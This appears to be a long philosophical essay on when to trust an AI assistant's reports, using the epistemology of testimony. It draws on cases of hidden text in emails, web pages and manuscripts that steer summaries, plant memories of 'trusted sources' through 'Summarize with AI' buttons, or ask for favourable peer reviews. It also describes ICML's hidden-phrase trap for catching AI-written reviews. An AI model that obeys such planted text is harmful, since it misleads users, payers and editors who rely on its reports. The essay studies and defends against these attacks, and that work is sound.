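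Fricker also defines trustworthiness narrowly. As a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim on a given occasion when the claim would be true if the speaker made it. For an AI's report, the matching condition is that if the assistant reported that an email says something, the email would say it. A sender can plant text in a single message, so an assistant can meet this condition for ninety-nine emails and fail it for the hundredth. Even if the assistant has a good record with other people's emails, the reader still needs to monitor this one.

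Fricker thought that the need for monitoring favoured reductionism, since a view that allows trust by default seems to let the hearer stop paying attention. Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, reply that anti-reductionists can require monitoring too. They can say that only hearers who would notice a defeater if there were one have the right to believe, which excludes Polyanna. On this view, a hearer who is paying attention and finds nothing wrong may believe the speaker without first having evidence that the speaker is reliable.

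This reply seems right, so both sides can give a Gmail user the same advice about the false password warning. They still differ over Gibney's invoice. An attentive reader would find nothing wrong with €46,200, which would satisfy Goldberg and Henderson's condition. A local reductionist would also want evidence that this assistant gets amounts right when the sender may be hostile. For a payment of that size, the reductionist's demand is more sensible, particularly as opening the email would meet it.

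### Why content is a better guide than manner

Herbert separates two kinds of monitoring. A hearer can attend to the speaker's behaviour, such as fidgeting or tone of voice, or compare what the speaker says with what the hearer already believes.

People are bad at telling when a stranger is lying. In the usual experiment, students watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge which ones are telling the truth. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed 384 research samples and found success rates within a few percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) concludes that monitoring for lies in such studies is no more reliable than blind trust, although the methods people use to uncover lies outside the laboratory give some reason to be less pessimistic.

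An AI summary gives the reader even fewer cues. The assistant has no face or voice, and it isn't nervous about a lie. The sender is the dishonest one, and the assistant removes any clumsy wording that might have exposed the sender when it rewrites the message in its usual fluent prose. Timing doesn't help either, since most of Gibney's manipulated summaries arrived sooner than the honest ones, but by a second at most.

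Comparing the content with background knowledge works better. Someone who knows that a summary is only supposed to describe the email will find it strange that this one reports a stolen password. But this can only catch claims that conflict with something the reader knows. The employee who receives Gibney's invoice could spot the false amount by remembering the agreed price, but a colleague who had never heard of the order could not, however alert they were.

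Herbert doubts that monitoring is needed, at least if its purpose is to make beliefs reliable. Most people tell the truth, because they'd feel guilty about lying and others would resent it. Herbert compares believing them to drawing marbles blindfolded from a jar with 90 red ones and 10 blue. Most of the marbles drawn will be red even if no one inspects them.

The comparison with the jar fits email summaries in one respect, since probably only a small fraction are manipulated, but the manipulated ones are not evenly mixed in with the rest. To take invented numbers, suppose that ten of 10,000 summaries are manipulated, and that 40, including those ten, contain an urgent warning with a phone number. Someone who believes every summary will be right 99.9% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time about the urgent warnings, where a mistake could cost them their savings. By checking just those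 40, they would catch all ten. Monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even when nearly all summaries are honest, if attackers favor certain kinds of claim.

### Signs a reader can see in the summary

A sign should lower trust to the extent that it is more common in manipulated summaries than in honest ones, so a request to act is fairly weak evidence of manipulation. Attackers usually need the reader to do something, such as send money or open a file, so manipulated summaries tend to include a request. But honest summaries of emails from a manager or a dentist tend to include one too. The kind of action requested matters more. Barracuda advises companies to have a person approve every payment and every change to a supplier's details.

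Urgency makes a request more suspicious, because an attacker has a motive to discourage checking. Many honest emails are urgent too, but opening the email takes only a few seconds, so urgency is rarely a good reason not to check it.

Whoever planted a phone number or link in the warning controls what happens when the reader uses it to check. Someone who doubts the password warning and calls the number will reach the attacker, who will say the danger is real. Figueroa recommends that companies scan Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flag or suppress what they find. A reader without such a filter can check the warning by calling a number they already had.

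A summary that claims an authority the sender lacks is much more serious. A summary of one email should contain only what is in that email, and a stranger writing about a delivery would not know whether the recipient's password is safe. A password warning from that stranger is a sign of incompetence in Fricker's sense, whatever the stranger's motives. Google might know about a stolen password, but it would have no reason to report it in a summary of someone else's email.

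Content unrelated to the email's subject is also a reason to doubt a summary. The reader can check for this without opening the email, because the inbox shows the sender and subject line. Legitimate emails sometimes include unrelated details, so a note on parking at the end of a meeting invitation isn't suspicious, but a password warning there is. Staying on subject is only weak evidence that a summary is trustworthy, because a forged message in a thread can do so throughout.

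A reader could have seen all five of these signs in the false warning from the Gemini demonstration. Breen's version had a sixth, because the summary itself mentioned hidden content.

### When the assistant reports instructions

An assistant's statement that it found instructions in a document is the most direct sign of manipulation a reader can get. In Saxton's test, the fake council page contained the false claim that the bin subscription was free, along with instructions meant to make the assistant run a command, start another agent, or send Saxton's configuration files to an outside address. One of the three routes used an agent that could do such things, but Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, agents or sent emails. The assistant had also listed the instructions it found, so Saxton could see from the answer alone that somebody had tampered with the page.

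The list had only four of the six instructions. That did no harm here, since the other two never reached the model. But an assistant can only list what it has recognised as an instruction. In Howard's quiz, both assistants ignored the hidden text that looked like orders but still solved the hidden sixth problem. The model in Gibney's test gave no warning, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a document is free of manipulation.

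Such a warning doesn't prove bad intent either. While assessing sources for another project, Saxton found two that addressed AI readers directly. One, a software company's technical documentation, told any AI to fetch an index file first, probably just to help it find its way around. The reader should therefore consider what the instructions were for, if the assistant says. A direction to an index file is much less worrying than an attempt to change the price.

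### What a sign does to the rest of the report

Suppose the recipient of the Gemini email realises that the password warning is false. It would be a mistake to keep relying on the rest of the summary, which might say that a delivery will arrive on Thursday. The false warning is an undercutting defeater for the whole report, because a language model produces every word of a summary from all the text it has received, and text that changed the last sentence could have changed the others too. The summaries of Gibney's altered email gave the wrong amount and date, and they also left out the deadline, which is the kind of omission a reader can't detect from the summary alone.

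The delivery may well be coming on Thursday, just as the £52 fee was correct in Saxton's test, but the householder would know that only by opening the page. They couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the assistant had resisted all of the manipulation or only the obvious parts.

The recipient might ask Gemini whether the password warning is genuine. A yes would be very weak evidence, because Gemini would still be working from the same email, and any hidden text that produced the warning could also produce the yes. Starting a new conversation doesn't help if Gemini has to read the email again. If Gemini instead replies that the email contains hidden text, the recipient should take that seriously, since an attacker probably wouldn't want it to say so.

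To find out whether the warning is real, the recipient needs evidence that the sender couldn't have influenced. If they open the email, they will see that the visible message doesn't mention a password. They can also check their Google account for an alert, without using anything in the summary to get there.

Reading the email is not always enough. In the office phishing email that Barracuda found, the attacker wanted the recipient to go back to the message, which contained an attachment and its password. If a summary had mentioned the attachment, the recipient could have confirmed that detail by checking the email, but would still have had to decide whether to believe the sender. The recipient should have checked with the supposed sender through another channel before opening the file.

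## A "Summarize with AI" button that changes the assistant's memory: is the AI a witness or an instrument?

The hidden text in the Gmail demonstration affected only the summary of the email that contained it. Some companies have tried to create a longer-lasting effect by getting people's assistants to store a good opinion of the company.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in, normally to summarise the page. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that some of these buttons add a request to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source.

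This can work because most assistants now have a memory that lasts between conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the software stores short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian", and puts them in front of the user's question at the start of each new conversation.

Suppose an office manager clicks one of these buttons on a payroll company's blog and gets an accurate summary of the article. Three weeks later, the manager gives the assistant the terms of three payroll providers, including that company, and asks which would suit a firm of twelve people. The assistant recommends the company whose blog had the button, and the manager signs up without reading any of the terms.

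The manager could have noticed the extra request. Hovering over the button would have shown the full web address with the request in it, and the request would have appeared in the assistant's input box. The company might also still be in the list of stored memories. But someone who only wanted a summary could easily miss all of this.

### What Microsoft counted

The researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests were meant to store a whole advertisement in the assistant's memory, with product features and selling points. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools promoted as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

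This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants, but it is little evidence of whether they succeed. For the button to mislead the office manager, the assistant has to store the note, the note has to change a later answer, and the manager has to act on that answer. Microsoft used a made-up website to show that an assistant could store such a note. It also found that the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred.

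The study doesn't include a count of people who clicked, although Microsoft gives its customers a search that finds employees who did. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. The sample came from email, so it doesn't show how common these buttons are on websites.

Later work has not filled the gap. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported in August 2026 that Forcepoint, the company behind the invoice test, had published a threat model for planted memories. In it, hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an AI agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks. A threat model describes what an attacker could do but doesn't measure how often it happens to people.

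The best evidence that a stored memory can distort later answers comes from ordinary memories that nobody planted. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a list of irrelevant facts about the user. They asked each question three times and counted a failure if a memory clearly and inappropriately influenced any of the answers. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

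These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the team searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. When they shuffled the memories between questions at random, the failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. The models tested are also about a year old. Few other measurements are available for comparison, since *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) names only one other test aimed directly at this problem, which is about private information.

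The payroll note is harder to guard against than the irrelevant memories in that study. To the model, it looks like a preference the manager once expressed, which is the kind of information memory is meant to supply. A note that a company is a trusted source on payroll is also relevant to a question about payroll, so even a perfect relevance filter would let it through. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a relevance filter that passed on only memories that closely matched the question. At its strictest, it cut the average rate of inappropriate influence from 50% to zero, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%.

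### Why an altered assistant is different from an altered document

In the invoice test, the hidden text was in the invoice. Here, an expert who examined all three sets of terms would find no sign of tampering, because the change was made to other text that the assistant combines with them.

Zverev and colleagues tried to separate documents from requests by rotating the embeddings of the document's tokens. That wouldn't have prevented this, because the instruction to remember the company reached the assistant as the manager's own request, not as part of a document.

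The change also makes the assistant's past accuracy weaker evidence about its next report. Suppose the manager had checked 40 earlier reports against the documents and found 38 faithful. The assistant wrote all 40 before the note was in its memory, so they are good evidence about the next report only if the note doesn't affect it. The note probably doesn't affect a summary of fire regulations, so the record is almost as useful there as before. The record is much less useful for a comparison that includes the payroll company. A change of model, like Google's replacement of Gemini 3.5 Flash, also makes an old record less useful, but it doesn't systematically favour one payroll company.

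Checking the summary against the blog post wouldn't have helped either. The summary was accurate, so a careful manager who checked it would have trusted the assistant more just as it became less reliable about payroll.

I suspect a note naming a trusted source affects which documents an assistant consults and which company it puts first more than it affects what the assistant says a given document contains. If so, the assistant could summarize one provider's terms faithfully and still give a biased recommendation. A stored advertisement is a bigger threat to faithfulness, because the assistant could report a feature from the advertisement as if the terms promised it.

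The manager would struggle to detect any of this from the answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,536 answers to real shoppers' questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request, so an unexpected recommendation is weak evidence of tampering. General scepticism may not be enough to protect the manager. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

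### The assistant as a witness

If a colleague had recommended the payroll company, the manager would be taking the colleague's word for it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can take an AI's word for something in the same way.

Some hold that AI output can be testimony. According to Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Christopher Green argues that a belief can have the same content and justification whether it came from a person or a machine. The hearer uses the same ability to understand both and experiences them in the same way, so Green sees no need for a separate category for beliefs that come from machines.

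*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people ordinarily treat AI assistants as informants. The term comes from Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), which distinguishes an *informant*, who tells us something, from a *source of information*, from which we can work something out. A guest who says it is raining is an informant, while a guest who arrives with a dripping umbrella and says nothing is a source of information. Petruzella notes that, unlike with a thermometer, people object to an assistant's claims, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive.

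That may well be true, but it doesn't show that they are right to. People also argue with satnavs.

Most philosophers of testimony think that only people can testify. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of systems such as ChatGPT fake testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, base a similar conclusion on responsibility, following Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it and act accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave. The child has said the words without making the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine can't make claims either, because nobody can hold it responsible for them. They conclude that its output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

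As an account of evidence, this seems too strong. If 38 of 40 reports were faithful, the manager has some reason to expect the next one to be faithful, whether or not anybody accepts responsibility for it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take this view, which philosophers call reliabilism. On their account, an AI's outputs are justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it has no intentions or understanding. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a manager who relies on the record is accepting responsibility for the report. But then their condition would be so easy to meet that it would rule out very little.

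They are more persuasive about who is responsible for a mistake. The assistant's maker didn't write the note. The payroll company wrote it but never saw the manager's question, and the manager clicked the button without knowing what it did. So nobody takes responsibility for the recommendation as a colleague would.

To the extent that the note affected the answer, the manager is taking the payroll company's word for its own merits while believing that the advice is independent. The company is the only party that set out to make the manager think well of it. Most people discount an advertisement's claims because they know who paid for it, but the manager has no chance to do that here.

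### The assistant as an instrument

The rival view is that an AI's report is more like the reading on a gauge. Freiman describes Ernest Sosa's view that we may trust our senses by default, because evolution gave us senses that work, but that we need a reason to trust an instrument. We get that reason from experience, because the more we use an instrument successfully, the more support we have for relying on it.

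Alan Millar uses the example of a fuel gauge, which Freiman also discusses. A driver can learn from the gauge how much fuel is in the tank because the fuel causes the reading. On this view, a planted memory is an additional cause of the AI's report, as if a garage had bent the needle towards empty to sell more petrol. The needle would still move as the tank filled and emptied, so the gauge would seem to be working, but the driver's years of experience with it would be out of date.

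Freiman objects that accounts like these were made for lights and dials, and that they focus on whether the device and the user's eyes are reliable, with too little attention to a sentence's content. An assistant can indeed be wrong about anything it can put into words, while a fuel gauge measures only one thing. But this difference only rules out giving the assistant a single reliability score, and the instrument view can allow a separate score for each kind of claim.

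### Views in between

Freiman proposes a third category, *technology-based beliefs*, for beliefs that people get from a non-human source that uses ordinary language. This category lets philosophers examine the content of a machine's sentences without attributing intentions to the machine.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, replies that a new category doesn't tell anyone when to rely on an AI. New definitions can also exclude cases that matter. In a later paper, Freiman defined "AI-testimony" partly by requiring that no human be directly involved in producing it. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays with AI and submits one. The professor realises that an AI wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because a human picked the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony. The payroll recommendation raises the same problem, since a marketer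 helped shape it.

Bell suggests that we reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. A conclusion about a human also applies to an AI when the two share the observable features that make it true of the human, and no known difference between them stops it from holding for the AI. For example, we prefer a human expert who has a good record and no conflict of interest, because these make the expert more likely to be right. An AI can also have a good record or something like a conflict of interest, so the same advice applies when choosing between two AI systems.

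The payroll note is a harder test. A human adviser's good record is a reason to rely on their next advice because skill and honesty usually last. Bell lists the possibility of hacking among the features of AI that have no human counterpart, and a memory that one click can change seems to belong on the same list. So the simple comparison with a human adviser fails here by Bell's own conditions.

But Bell also lets us adjust the imagined human until the comparison fits. We could imagine an adviser who writes clients' preferences in a notebook but never remembers where an entry came from, and a salesman who has slipped in a page. We wouldn't call the adviser dishonest, but we would want to see the notebook, and we'd doubt any recent advice about payroll. A sensible driver would treat the bent gauge the same way, so the two views recommend much the same thing.

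### Trust and mere reliance

Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) explains why it can still feel as though the assistant has let the manager down. Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have used his daily walk as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, which leaves us open to harm if they don't have any.

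If assistants have no good will, the manager can rely on one but can't trust it in Baier's sense. Álvarez and Espinosa drew the same distinction between relying on machines and trusting them. The way assistants write can blur this distinction, because "I'd choose this one" sounds like a friend's advice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini.

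The distinction affects what it is rational to believe, because betrayal and malfunction are evidence of different things. If an accountant secretly takes a commission from a payroll company, the client has reason to doubt the accountant's tax advice too, since the commission is evidence of the accountant's character. A note planted in an assistant's memory is not evidence of the assistant's character, so a manager who reacted as if betrayed by the assistant might stop believing its summaries of fire regulations without good reason.

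The payroll company did betray the manager's trust by offering a summary and secretly asking the assistant for something else. The manager therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the company's documents, including those the assistant reports faithfully.

### What the manager can do about it

Suppose the manager now finds the note in the assistant's memory. On the view that AI output is testimony, the manager might be able to blame the assistant, though few people who hold that view would want to. On the other views, the payroll company is to blame, and perhaps also the assistant's maker if it could easily have stopped a link from changing the memory. Whom to blame is the clearest practical difference between the views, but it doesn't affect which payroll provider is best.

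The views also suggest different ways of checking. Microsoft advises people to ask the assistant why it recommends something and to request references, which is how one would question an informant. The references are more useful than the explanation because the manager can open them, whereas the assistant writes the explanation with the same note in its memory.

A user who looks at the stored memories is treating the assistant as a source of information, and this usually gives better, though not conclusive, evidence. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may leave things out, and that the list of sources below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Assistants also differ in how much they show, and Notebookcheck considers Claude the most transparent of those it compared.

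If the manager deletes the note, the 40 earlier reports become good evidence again, provided nothing else has changed and no trace of the note remains. Deleting the conversation in which the assistant saved the note may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from conversations, so the manager would have to delete both the memory and the conversation.

The manager can also ask the same question with the memory switched off, which would be impossible with a human witness. In ChatGPT, this means opening a temporary chat and selecting "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts. Recommendations vary even with the same settings, so a single comparison would show little. But suppose the manager asks five times with the memory on and five times with it off, and the payroll company comes first in all five answers with the memory and in one of the five without it.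 If the memory made no difference, the chance that the six answers putting the company first would include all five given with the memory on is 5 in 210, or about 2%. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a witness might never try this, though it is an obvious way to test a gauge that seems faulty.

Whether the assistant is a witness or an instrument makes much less difference to how confident the manager should be. The distinction matters most for a new user with no track record to judge the assistant by. An anti-reductionist who counts AI output as testimony could allow that user to believe it by default, but Sosa's account of instruments would not. An experienced user who has found a planted note has both a track record and a defeater. On either view, that user should doubt what the assistant says about payroll providers until the note is gone, but can rely on it for fire regulations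 about as much as before.

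## A manuscript under peer review: how can a novice judge an expert?

The payroll company put its request in a button on its website, and some scientists have put similar requests in their own papers. Journals and conferences normally ask a few other researchers to review a manuscript before publishing it, and some of those reviewers now give the job to an AI.

In July 2025 reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) containing hidden requests for a favourable AI review. The requests were concealed by methods such as white or tiny type, so a person looking at the page would see nothing unusual. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that *Nature* then found 18 such preprints in its own search, but that it was unclear how much effect the requests had. One co-author, a professor at Waseda University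 in Japan, defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers". Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in South Korea, thought the requests were too consistently self-serving for that defence to be plausible.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found hidden requests for a favourable review in a handful of papers it had already accepted. It didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. But in ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers call such requests scientific misconduct, even where the rules forbid reviewers to use AI. They compare them to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They consider hidden text acceptable if it is meant to detect reviewers' use of AI.

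Authors are still hiding requests in their manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found one inside a figure in a preprint. The letters were tiny and the same colour as the graph. Brown found them by searching the text of the PDF, which anyone could have done. The journal's version didn't contain the request.

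### ICML's marker phrases

For its 2026 conference, ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. One policy banned language models completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers checked for AI-written reviews. They drew up a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF for any AI to include both in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a person writing their own review would be very unlikely to include the chosen pair by chance. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) stresses that the choice must also be independent of the paper's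 content, since otherwise the subject might lead a human reviewer to the same words.

The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with a submission of their own. The conference rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

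Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only pointed out the hidden text. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden text over 80% of the time.

### What the flagged reviews show

Senior researchers rely on reviewers when they decide on papers. In these 795 cases, an AI reproduced words that someone had planted in a manuscript, and a human expert failed to catch them before submitting the review. The experts worked in machine learning, and most risked losing a paper of their own. So a person's name on a review is weak evidence that they checked what an AI wrote in it. Anyone who relied on one of these reviews was worse off than the householder who asked about bin collections, because the householder knew that the answer came from an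 AI.

The phrases were harmless, though, so some reviewers may have noticed an odd expression and left it in. The same people might have deleted a false statement about the experiments if they had read the paper closely enough to recognise one. The flagged reviewers had also broken a promise, so they may be more careless than people who use AI openly. The flags show that steered text can get past experts, but not how often it gets past an expert who is trying to check.

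They also don't show how many reviewers used AI. If every model had followed the planted text exactly 80% of the time, and every offender had pasted in the answer unchanged, the true number of such reviews would be about 990. But reviewers could also reword the answer or remove the hidden text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The 506 flagged reviewers were about 3% of everyone who reviewed for the conference. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted any use of AI and the 3% is a share of all reviewers, including those allowed to use it, but the organisers probably missed a great deal of AI use.

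The flags don't measure the quality of the reviews, and Agarwal and colleagues say they made no judgement about it. A flagged review could have been better than the one its reviewer would have written alone. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at another conference, AAAI 2026, which provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors.

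ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies. Dudík found that the policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But the experiment didn't directly compare AI reviews with human ones. Many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, and some under the permissive policy may not have used it, so the two groups may have worked in fairly similar ways.

The 80% figure may not hold for later models either. It also concerns a harmless request that a model could easily take for part of the job, like the sixth problem in Howard's quiz, whereas a request for praise is more obviously improper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with planted text meant to influence their judgement, and two of them changed their scores only mildly on some measures. One of those two has a final stage that combines the reviews without receiving the planted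 text, which may have protected it. A third system had the smallest average change, but the changes varied so widely from paper to paper that the average is a poor guide to any particular manuscript.

### The dispute over NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden phrases in 2026. It forbids reviewers from uploading manuscripts to chatbots because the manuscripts are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers used hidden text to request phrases that could appear in almost any review.

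Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which can make hidden words visible. He assumed the paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own.

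Auer argues that a trap based on a presumption of bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Atito thinks the method doesn't address the larger problems of peer review and puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, replies that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews. The NeurIPS committee tells reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper. The committee declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the method less effective.

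Auer's complaint about bad faith is hard to defend after hundreds of ICML reviewers broke an explicit agreement. His own mistake is a better argument against the method, because a reviewer who finds the text and has not heard of the trap may punish innocent authors, and the committee can only correct reviewers who write to it. ICML protected against false flags by picking rare combinations of phrases at random. If NeurIPS put the same everyday phrases in every paper, it would not have that protection.

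Hidden text is a reason to doubt an AI's report, no matter who planted it. Asking who would gain from the text helps identify who planted it. A request for praise benefits the paper's authors, but a request for a stock phrase does not. Lin used the same reasoning against the authors who said they were only trying to catch lazy reviewers.

### The novice's problem

Suppose an editor at a medical journal is handling a manuscript about a blood test for early kidney disease. The editor is not a kidney specialist and has not read the manuscript. A human reviewer writes that the authors never tried the test on a new group of patients. According to an AI's report, the authors tried it at a second hospital and it worked well there.

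Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. A novice here is someone with no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in their opinion to use it. Trusting by default doesn't help, because the editor can't believe both the reviewer and the AI when they disagree.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Similarly, the editor can find out whether the AI received the whole manuscript. If the results from the second hospital appear only in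 a chart and the software extracted only text, the AI had no basis for reporting them.

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice can't tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. The same statement can be esoteric from one position and exoteric from another. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see.

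"The authors tried the test at a second hospital" is esoteric for the editor only until the editor opens the manuscript and checks. "The trial at the second hospital was good enough" may stay esoteric, because an editor can read the manuscript several times and still be unable to judge the trial. An AI review usually both reports what the manuscript says and judges it, and *faithful* applies only to the reporting.

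This puts the editor in a better position than Goldman's novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to decide between experts: assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts. It calls the first extremely unpromising, since novices lack the experts' training. But when the issue is only what a document says, assessing it oneself is often quicker. Goldman's advice about assessing experts is most useful to the editor for deciding which statements to look up, and for judgements that looking them up would not settle.

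Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about experts: their arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, the agreement of other experts, and appraisals by third parties.

### Arguments, and why fluency can pass for them

A novice who can follow an expert's argument can accept the conclusion on that basis. Goldman calls this *direct* justification, and thinks it is rare because much of an expert's argument is esoteric. *Indirect* justification comes from watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never has an answer, the novice has some evidence that the first expert knows more, even though the novice can't judge the answers.

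A quick, confident reply to an objection is much weaker evidence when it comes from an AI, for the same reason that clear writing is. If the editor pastes in the reviewer's objection and asks for a reply, the AI will probably produce a confident one within seconds, whether or not the manuscript supports it.

Goldman was wary of judging people by how quickly and smoothly they answer, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's point that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for a good manner, as they do in the courts. AI companies have a similar incentive to make their systems write well, because customers can judge the writing at once but need effort to check its accuracy.

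The editor should therefore ask the AI for evidence that anyone could check. A statement such as "The third part of the results describes a validation at a second hospital" is more useful than a page of reasoning about why the validation was sound. If that part describes no second hospital, the manuscript may lack the validation, and the editor has reason to doubt the AI's other claims.

### Agreement and outside appraisal

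The editor could ask more experts, but Goldman warns against simply counting them. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A second kidney specialist who has read the manuscript independently would usually meet this condition. A second AI that reads the same file may not, because it may share the first one's mistakes.

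Appraisals by third parties include degrees, licences and professional ratings. Goldman considers these a form of agreement too, because an institution awards a degree to people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A degree is therefore only as good as the institution's knowledge. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which found that practitioners had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

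Benchmark scores serve as an AI's credentials, much as degrees do for a human expert. A score is evidence about the editor's question only if the benchmark tested something similar. A high score on science exam questions shows broad scientific knowledge, but a model with that knowledge can still misreport where a study's patients came from. A score from the company that made the model is also not really a third-party appraisal. Most benchmarks use documents that nobody has tampered with, so they don't show how a model handles a document whose author wants to mislead it. Published attack rates also need careful interpretation.

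Baumann and colleagues studied a case closer to the editor's. They compared how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026, a conference where detection software had classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. If you picked one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper would have the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time.

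The comparison somewhat favours the humans. Most reviews were human, so the human average for a paper usually drew on more reviews, and the people who made the decisions had read those reviews. Acceptance is also not the same as quality. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an AI's score as equal to a specialist's. It doesn't show whether the AI reviews described the papers faithfully.

### Whose interests matter

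If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other more. Goldman adds that interests can distort what people say even when they are sincere. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

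An editor would ask whether a human reviewer is a friend or rival of the authors. With an AI, the obvious question is what the company that made it wants. The company wants satisfied customers, which may make the AI too agreeable, but the company probably has no stake in this manuscript.

The manuscript's authors have a lot to gain from a good review, and the AI produces its review from their words. They could bribe a human reviewer, but they would have to find one willing to take the money and keep quiet. They can try to influence an AI without an accomplice, and at no cost, by hiding instructions to it in the manuscript. So the editor has to consider the authors' interests when judging the AI, much as one would consider who is paying an expert witness.

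The authors benefit if a report says that their test worked at a second hospital, or leaves out a weakness, but not if it says that the test missed a third of early cases. An unfavourable statement could still be an honest mistake, but the authors are unlikely to have steered the AI into making it. The editor should therefore check the favourable claims against the manuscript first, and search it for limitations the report didn't mention.

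### Steering by wording alone

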